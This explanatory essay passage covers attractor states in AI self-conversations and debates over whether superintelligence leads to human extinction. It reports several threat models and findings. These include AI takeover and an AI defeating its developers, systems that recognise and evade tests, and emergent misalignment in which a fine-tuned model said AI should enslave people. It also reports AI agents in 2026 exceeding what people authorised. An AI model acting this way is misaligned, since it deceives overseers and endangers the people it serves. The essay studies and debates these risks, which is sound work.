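The share of safe answers rose more after conversations that reached the spiritual state than after those that didn't. But most of the conversations that reached it came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while most of the others came from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, so the larger improvement could be due to the models rather than the endpoint. A conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests to DeepSeek succeed less often. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the effect may come from having any long, stable conversation.

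### Comparing the results with the definition of an attractor

All three groups found that similar conversations often end similarly. Anthropic had 200 transcripts, Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran each model five times, and Ko and Geiping repeated some of their self-play debates three times. Five runs leave a lot of uncertainty. DeepSeek reached the spiritual state in all five of its free conversations, but a model that reached it 55% of the time would also do so in about one of every 20 sets of five conversations.

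Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested different starting points with DeepSeek. They opened three conversations with an arithmetic problem, and in two others they gave the copies the identity of a tax accountant or tax evader. None of the five reached the spiritual state. Ko and Geiping report a similar result from Bricknell, who mapped several model families in February 2026. DeepSeek-V3's conversations ended in distinct clusters, and Bricknell could predict which cluster a conversation would reach from the conversation used to start it. A model can therefore have several endpoints, so knowing which model is used isn't enough to predict where a conversation will go.

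Ko and Geiping varied the topic and replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with neutral ones. The models still ended in broadly similar regions. But every debate had the same overall format, so these starting points cover only a small part of the ways a conversation can begin.

None of the three groups tested whether a conversation returns to its earlier state after a small disturbance. They could let two copies of a model reach the spiritual state, replace one message with a question about train times, and continue for another 30 messages. If the copies answered the question and then returned to discussing cosmic unity, that would be evidence of an attractor. If they kept discussing trains, the spiritual state had only lasted until something interrupted it. Pairing a model with a different partner doesn't test this, because the partner keeps influencing every later message.

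The experiments were also short. The longest free conversations had 30 turns per copy, or 60 messages in all, and the debates had 20 turns in all. A style of conversation could last for 60 messages without being permanent, as a marble just past its tipping point can linger where the dip used to be before moving on. Ko and Geiping found that their debates were still drifting away from the original topic at the end.

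Work with users and tools differs from all of these conversations because new information keeps arriving from outside. If two copies of a model are repairing a program and a test fails, the error message depends on the program, not on the tone of their conversation. This might keep them on the task, but having a task is not always enough, since 13% of Anthropic's automated tests reached the spiritual state.

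The system card also reports that Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of Claude Opus 4, and found signs of extreme happiness or joy in 1,787 of them. About 4% of these were deep philosophical exchanges about consciousness, which is roughly 70 conversations, or 3 in every 10,000 screened. Anthropic screened for happiness and not for the spiritual state itself, so it may have missed some cases. The conversations were also between people and a single copy of the model, so a company that wants to know where a team of coding agents will be after a thousand steps would have to run such teams with their tools and count how often each outcome occurs.

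## Endpoint arguments about advanced AI

Nobody can run *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, hundreds of times and count the outcomes, as a company can with the same team of coding agents. It doesn't exist yet, and there might be no second attempt if the first goes badly. People who try to predict its effects therefore argue from general facts about goals, ability and competition. The best-known argument of this kind is that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, and its defenders hold that this endpoint is easier to predict than the events before it.

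### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where a given molecule will end up. Likewise, they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people. The book includes a story about an AI takeover, but only as one way it could happen.

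Physicists know why ice melts in hot water. The prediction about AI needs reasons of its own, and it depends on four claims.

Yudkowsky and Soares first claim that a superintelligence would steer effectively, meaning it would reach its goals in many different circumstances. The book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, compares this to Stockfish, which we expect to beat an amateur for the same reason. But Stockfish steers only chess games. To extend the forecast to the world, the book argues that training on long and difficult tasks favours systems that keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles, because persistence helps with almost any such task.

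The book also claims that the system would not have the aims its developers intended. Developers adjust an AI's parameters until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims directly, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. The main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection favoured would have been unlikely to predict that invention.

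Evolution provides a reference class of only one case, and critics can doubt that it is similar enough to AI training. Nobody inspected the motives that natural selection produced, while developers can test a model, change its training and try again. However, their tests might not work on a system that recognises them.

The claim that most unintended aims would be bad for people rests on a count of possible goals and the idea that resources are useful for almost any goal. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, by using the energy and materials they need to live. As with other counts, the result depends on how probable each possibility is assumed to be. Training on human writing might make some concern for people much more likely than a count of possible goals suggests.

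Even a little concern for people could be enough for an AI to spare the Earth. It would do so, for example, if it gave people's survival a millionth of the weight it gave everything else, and sparing the Earth meant giving up a billionth of the resources it could otherwise use. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI with some interest in people might not want them alive, healthy and free, because something that merely resembled them might suit it better. So the disagreement is about what exactly such an AI would care about, and comparing these fractions can't resolve it.

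Finally, the book claims that people could not stop such a system. This argument again rests on the difference in ability between people and the system, and also on people having only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. Developers can practise on weaker AI systems, but methods that work on those might fail on the first system able to defeat its developers.

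A chess engine that starts without a rook can lose to a strong player who has time to think. Similarly, people would start a conflict with a superintelligence with nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the superintelligence could make up for this by persuading or paying people, or by hacking. Thousands of games show how much ability compensates for missing material in chess, but nobody has a similar measurement for the real world.

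The coarse prediction that everyone will die describes an unambiguous and permanent outcome. But it has no deadline, and it applies only if someone builds a superintelligence using present methods. Until then, people can test the argument only through its other predictions.

### Are endpoints easier to predict?

People argued about this before the book came out. In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the institute wanted to persuade major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that could halt dangerous work.

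Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI and later a co-founder of Mechanize, objected in the comments. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% if there is no global pause. He put it below 20%. In his summary of their argument, a unified agent with its own long-term values appears and quickly improves itself until it can do almost anything physically possible. Its values have almost nothing to do with those its developers tried to give it, and it kills everyone.

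A chain of four claims has an 80% probability of being true if each claim, given those before it, has a probability of about 95%. If each has a probability of 80%, the chain's probability is 41%. But the chain's probability understates that of the outcome if other routes lead there too. One commenter recalled that Soares considers his own case *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough. Three independent routes with a probability of 40% each would give a combined probability of 78%. The commenter didn't know what Soares's routes were, so readers of the exchange could not check them.

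Barnett's main complaint was that a theory strong enough to predict extinction with such confidence should also make new predictions about what happens beforehand. He reported Yudkowsky's answer, that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points, and called it a cop-out that reversed the usual pattern in forecasting.

#### Climate, chemistry and decay

One commenter replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. Barnett answered that this compares an average with a single value. To show that endpoints are easier to predict, one would have to show that the climate of 2100 is more predictable than the climate of 2040. Lorenz's distinction supports Barnett. A climate forecast is easier than a weather forecast because it answers a different kind of question, not because it is about a later date.

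The commenter then offered an example that meets Barnett's condition. If the Gulf Stream will collapse some time before 2095, with a median date of 2050, a forecaster can be over 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100 but only about 60% sure that it will still exist in 2040. The logic is sound, but the confidence about 2100 comes from assuming that a collapse is coming. The dates resemble those in the Ditlevsens' estimate of when the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse, and that estimate proved far too sensitive to the choice of records.

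In another example from the exchange, chemists can easily predict the stable final state of a reaction, while the unstable states in between are hard even to observe. Barnett accepted this and replied that chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium. But he had seen no convincing argument that the world would settle into a particular, easily predicted state after human-level AI arrived, regardless of how people developed it. Even if it did, someone would still have to show that everybody is dead in that equilibrium. Even the deficiency zero theorem requires a complete list of the reactions, and nobody has an equivalent list for a society with superintelligence.

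The commenter also mentioned a radioactive atom that is almost certain to decay within the hour. The comparison works only if the chance of catastrophe doesn't shrink too fast. If the chance stays at 5% a year, the probability of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.6%. If it starts at 5% but halves every ten years as safety methods improve, the probability that the catastrophe never happens is about 47%. Physicists have measured the atom's half-life, but people disagree about whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe would fall, and the comparison isn't evidence either way.

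#### What would it mean to win?

Barnett thought the comparison with Stockfish left out too much. In chess, two players have opposite aims, and the rules define a win. He asked why people and AI would be playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and why all people would count as one player and all AI systems as another. He also asked whether the AI would want to win at all. Winning could mean ending up with more resources than people have, or it could mean killing everyone.

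A defender can partly answer this by pointing out that the conflict needn't be total, because an AI that wants the land and energy people depend on already has a reason to take them. But this answer relies on the claims about an AI's aims, and the chess example supports only the claim that an able player tends to get what it wants. If there are many AI systems with different aims, some might also trade with people or restrain one another, which has no counterpart in chess.

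#### Should a theory of the endpoint predict anything earlier?

Another commenter defended a modest version of Barnett's demand, arguing that someone with a correct theory of the endpoint can usually predict some things about the path, though not everything. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where telescopes will see it on the way, but not its colour. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also had an estimate for two months.

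A third commenter gave a counterexample. Long before anyone had a working aircraft, Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly. Birds fly, so no law of physics forbids it, and this reasoning didn't depend on any particular aircraft design. Superintelligence may be similar, since brains show that intelligence is possible and nothing suggests that humans have reached its maximum. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to inferring a probability above 80% from that. Leonardo could not have worked out from birds how likely human flight was by 1600, or what people would use it for.

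Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, questioned the word "unfalsifiable", arguing that it describes a relation between two theories. If they make the same predictions up to some date, evidence from before then can't favor either one, so the label can't count against only one of them. That is correct for such theories, but the ones in this dispute may differ before the end. If MIRI's theory makes a sudden jump in ability more likely than Barnett's does, years of steady progress should count against it. Kokotajlo's own case suggests that such predictions are possible. He described his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, and Barnett told him that he wouldn't call them unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

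Alex Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking is part of the counting debate, reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. He said that people at MIRI seemed to have become more confident over time. If observations had caused this, he argued, other observations would have made them less confident, so their theory must have made predictions all along. Someone replied that people can also learn by thinking, as mathematicians do, and Turner said he had meant confidence based on observation. His argument still supports asking people at MIRI to write down in advance which observations would lower their estimate.

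Part of the disagreement is about whether present systems are evidence about superintelligence at all. One commenter argued that language models had removed MIRI's older reasons for expecting trouble, because they mostly do what people ask. Another replied that ChatGPT's behaviour could refute a prediction about superintelligence only if superintelligence is built in a similar way. But if present systems reveal little about later ones, their failures can't support MIRI's argument either.

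### An endpoint that nobody aims for

Barnett expected the main risks to come long after people had gradually handed control to AI systems and stopped doing most of the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop an endpoint argument along these lines. The argument doesn't assume a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that plans a takeover.

One endpoint argument about advanced AI begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People can vote and choose what to buy, but these institutions also need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can do without people and have less reason to look after them. A loss in one area makes losses in the others worse. For example, people who earn less have less money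 to influence politics.

This prediction rests on competition. Suppose two groups of firms start at the same size, but people make the decisions in one group, which grows by 3% a year, while AI makes them in the other, which grows by 6%. The second group would have about two thirds of their combined business after 25 years and about 95% after a century, even if no firm intended this result. A society in which people have little influence would then be an attractor, and it might be hard to leave because people would have lost the income and power needed to change it.

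One objection is that AI systems that truly serve their users would warn them about what was happening and help them agree on rules. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a warning doesn't remove the incentive. Every fishing crew may know the stock is collapsing and still do better by catching more today. But countries sometimes solve such problems, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

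People might also keep their power without being needed for work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they receive a large share of public spending. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and so have a reason to support them. States funded by oil are a closer comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Many of them have been undemocratic, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. If that comparison holds, there is more than one attractor, and which one a country reaches may depend on the institutions it has when AI replaces its workers.

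The endpoint is also coarse. "People have little influence" covers a comfortable life under institutions that nobody controls as well as poverty and extinction, and the argument does not predict which will follow. It does, however, meet Barnett's demand for earlier predictions. If it is right, wages should make up a shrinking share of income, and taxes on work a shrinking share of government revenue. Neither trend would be decisive, because both would also appear in a future where people live well from owning shares in AI companies.

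### What recent evidence adds

The claims about steering and aims are partly open to experiment. Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran models many times on the same problem and split the errors in two. The *bias* is the difference between the average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. For numerical answers,

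average squared error = bias² + variance.

They define a model's *incoherence* as the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an incoherence of 0. A model that answers −3 half the time and 3 the other half has an incoherence of 1. A model that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/(9 + 4), or about 31%.

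The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In all of them, the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors were. The effect of model size varied by experiment, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for a minimum. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

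If this pattern continues, it counts against the claim that a highly capable AI would reliably pursue an unintended aim. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as systematic error grows. If a harder task raises the squared bias from 1 to 4 and the variance from 1 to 8, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. The study also measured failures at tasks people set. An AI hiding an unintended aim would mostly answer these correctly for now, and correct answers add nothing to bias or variance. A system can also act differently each time and still reach the same broad outcome, as a good driver can take different routes to the same place.

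Jan Betley and colleagues studied unintended aims more directly in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They gave GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. On a small set of selected questions, it did so about 20% of the time, for instance by saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for use in a security class. The code alone therefore can't explain the change, and the apparent purpose of writing it seems to matter.

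Before publication the team also surveyed experts, who found such results highly unexpected. The results support the claim that developers can train a model on one thing and get another. They fit less well with the idea that unintended aims would be arbitrary, because the model came to resemble a familiar kind of villain from human writing rather than something with an alien goal like making paperclips. Researchers at OpenAI later found that training on a few hundred good examples could undo the change. These findings don't show what would happen in a system that could resist retraining.

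In 2026, AI agents from more than one company went beyond what people had authorised them to do. Researchers had warned about this in general terms for years but had not foreseen the particular targets, methods or dates. Such behaviour is likely if agents seek power, but also if they are careless or fixated on a test score, so on its own it is only slight evidence for an endpoint that depends on power-seeking.

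### Limits and destinations

A forecaster can also mistake a theoretical limit for the place where a process will end. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describe a continuum of machine intelligence whose endpoint is *universal AI*. They measure intelligence by an agent's average performance on all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight for simpler tasks. In the usual notation, the score of an agent π is

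Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all such tasks μ.

Here V(π, μ) is how well the agent does on the task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Universal AI is defined as the agent with the highest score. Theorists can prove a good deal about it, but no computer can run it, and real systems can only approach its score without reaching it.

This limit is therefore the top of a scale, as the speed of light is for speeds. Knowing the speed of light isn't enough to predict how fast spacecraft will travel in 2100. Genewein and colleagues say it will remain hard to predict when AI progress will level off, and at what level. Superintelligence as they define it is far below the limit, but it would still have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

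They estimate that *effective compute*, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing by about a factor of ten each year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11, rounded down). The effect on ability depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose research effort grows by 50% a year. If the effort needed for each advance grows by 40% a year, advances will come about four times as fast after 20 years. If it grows by 60%, they will come at about a quarter of the original speed. After one year the two cases differ by only about 13%, which would be hard to measure.

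The limit also doesn't determine what a given agent will try to achieve, because the score averages over tasks with every kind of reward and so ranks agents only by ability. The theory doesn't show that AI will become universal, or that a universal AI would have any particular goal.

The theoretical limit can still rule out some outcomes. Even the best possible agent can't learn from data faster than universal AI, and superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues also have separate reasons to doubt that progress will stop near the human level. Programs can run faster, remember more and share what they learn with exact copies of themselves, and these advantages increase with computing power. They make a plateau at exactly the human level look like a coincidence, but they don't show how far above that level progress would go.

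### Forecasts that people act on

Forecasts about AI concern the people who hear them, so they can change the outcome, whereas an astronomer's forecast changes an asteroid's path only if somebody launches a mission to divert it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. Both pauses followed incidents with OpenAI's agents, so it is unclear how much the earlier warnings contributed. A forecaster who had extended the trend in training would have missed both pauses.

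Such responses make forecasts hard to score. If companies slow down and no disaster happens, people who predicted one can say the warning worked, and their critics can say there was never any danger. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as Saffron Huang worried *AI 2027* might.

Forecasters can reply by making their predictions conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, much as Lorenz's second kind of prediction describes the climate if carbon dioxide doubles. A pause in AI development doesn't refute their prediction, and MIRI's stated aim is to ensure that no one ever builds a superintelligence.

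But the condition is harder to define for AI than for the climate. A reader of a critical essay on AI risk pointed out that climate scientists can describe a world without any effort to cut emissions, because a company gains nothing for itself by cutting them. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products controllable, so some safety work is part of ordinary development. Nobody expects a world with "AI without any safety effort", and two forecasters who give different probabilities may be imagining different amounts of effort.

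A pause can still test the views of people who disagree about what it achieves. Barnett expected a global pause mainly to delay the adoption of AI, with little effect on safety. MIRI wants people to build smarter-than-human systems only once they know how to do so safely, which would be pointless if a pause could not help them learn. Both sides could predict what researchers would discover in, for example, the first two years of a pause.

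### Precise numbers for weak arguments

This reader was discussing *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable model, or a record of good judgement, and in their view none of these is available for human extinction from AI.

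No past event is similar enough to serve as a reference class. The extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. In some fields, a model can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe. No comparable model exists of how AI technology and its governance will develop.

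The remaining option is judgement, and judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows:

| | AI experts | Experienced forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of estimates, up to | 0.25% | almost 0% |
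| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Highest quarter of estimates, from | 12% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the written explanations contained no quantitative models and were mostly speculation about what an AI might do.

They also argue that a track record can't show who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, chance differences between the sets hide the second forecaster's error. They calculate that exposing this error with squared-error scores would take on the order of a trillion forecasts.

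That figure depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 questions about independent events, each with a true chance of one in a million. The forecaster who gives 1% to each expects about ten of them to happen. Almost certainly none will, and if 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 23,000. So we can detect exaggerated estimates of small risks when many similar questions have known answers. Human extinction has no such set of questions, so the argument about track records rests mostly on the missing reference class.

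Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would increase the risk, which the essay also claims. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

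A government that declines to use a number still has to act as if the risk were above or below some level. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a loss of 1,000 units. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worthwhile on average when the risk is above 0.2%, and the median member of either group in the tournament would support it. If it costs 100 units, the risk would have to be above 20%, and most people in both groups would reject it. The choice depends on which group's judgement to trust only if the threshold falls between the two medians, as does the 2% threshold for a measure that costs 10 units.
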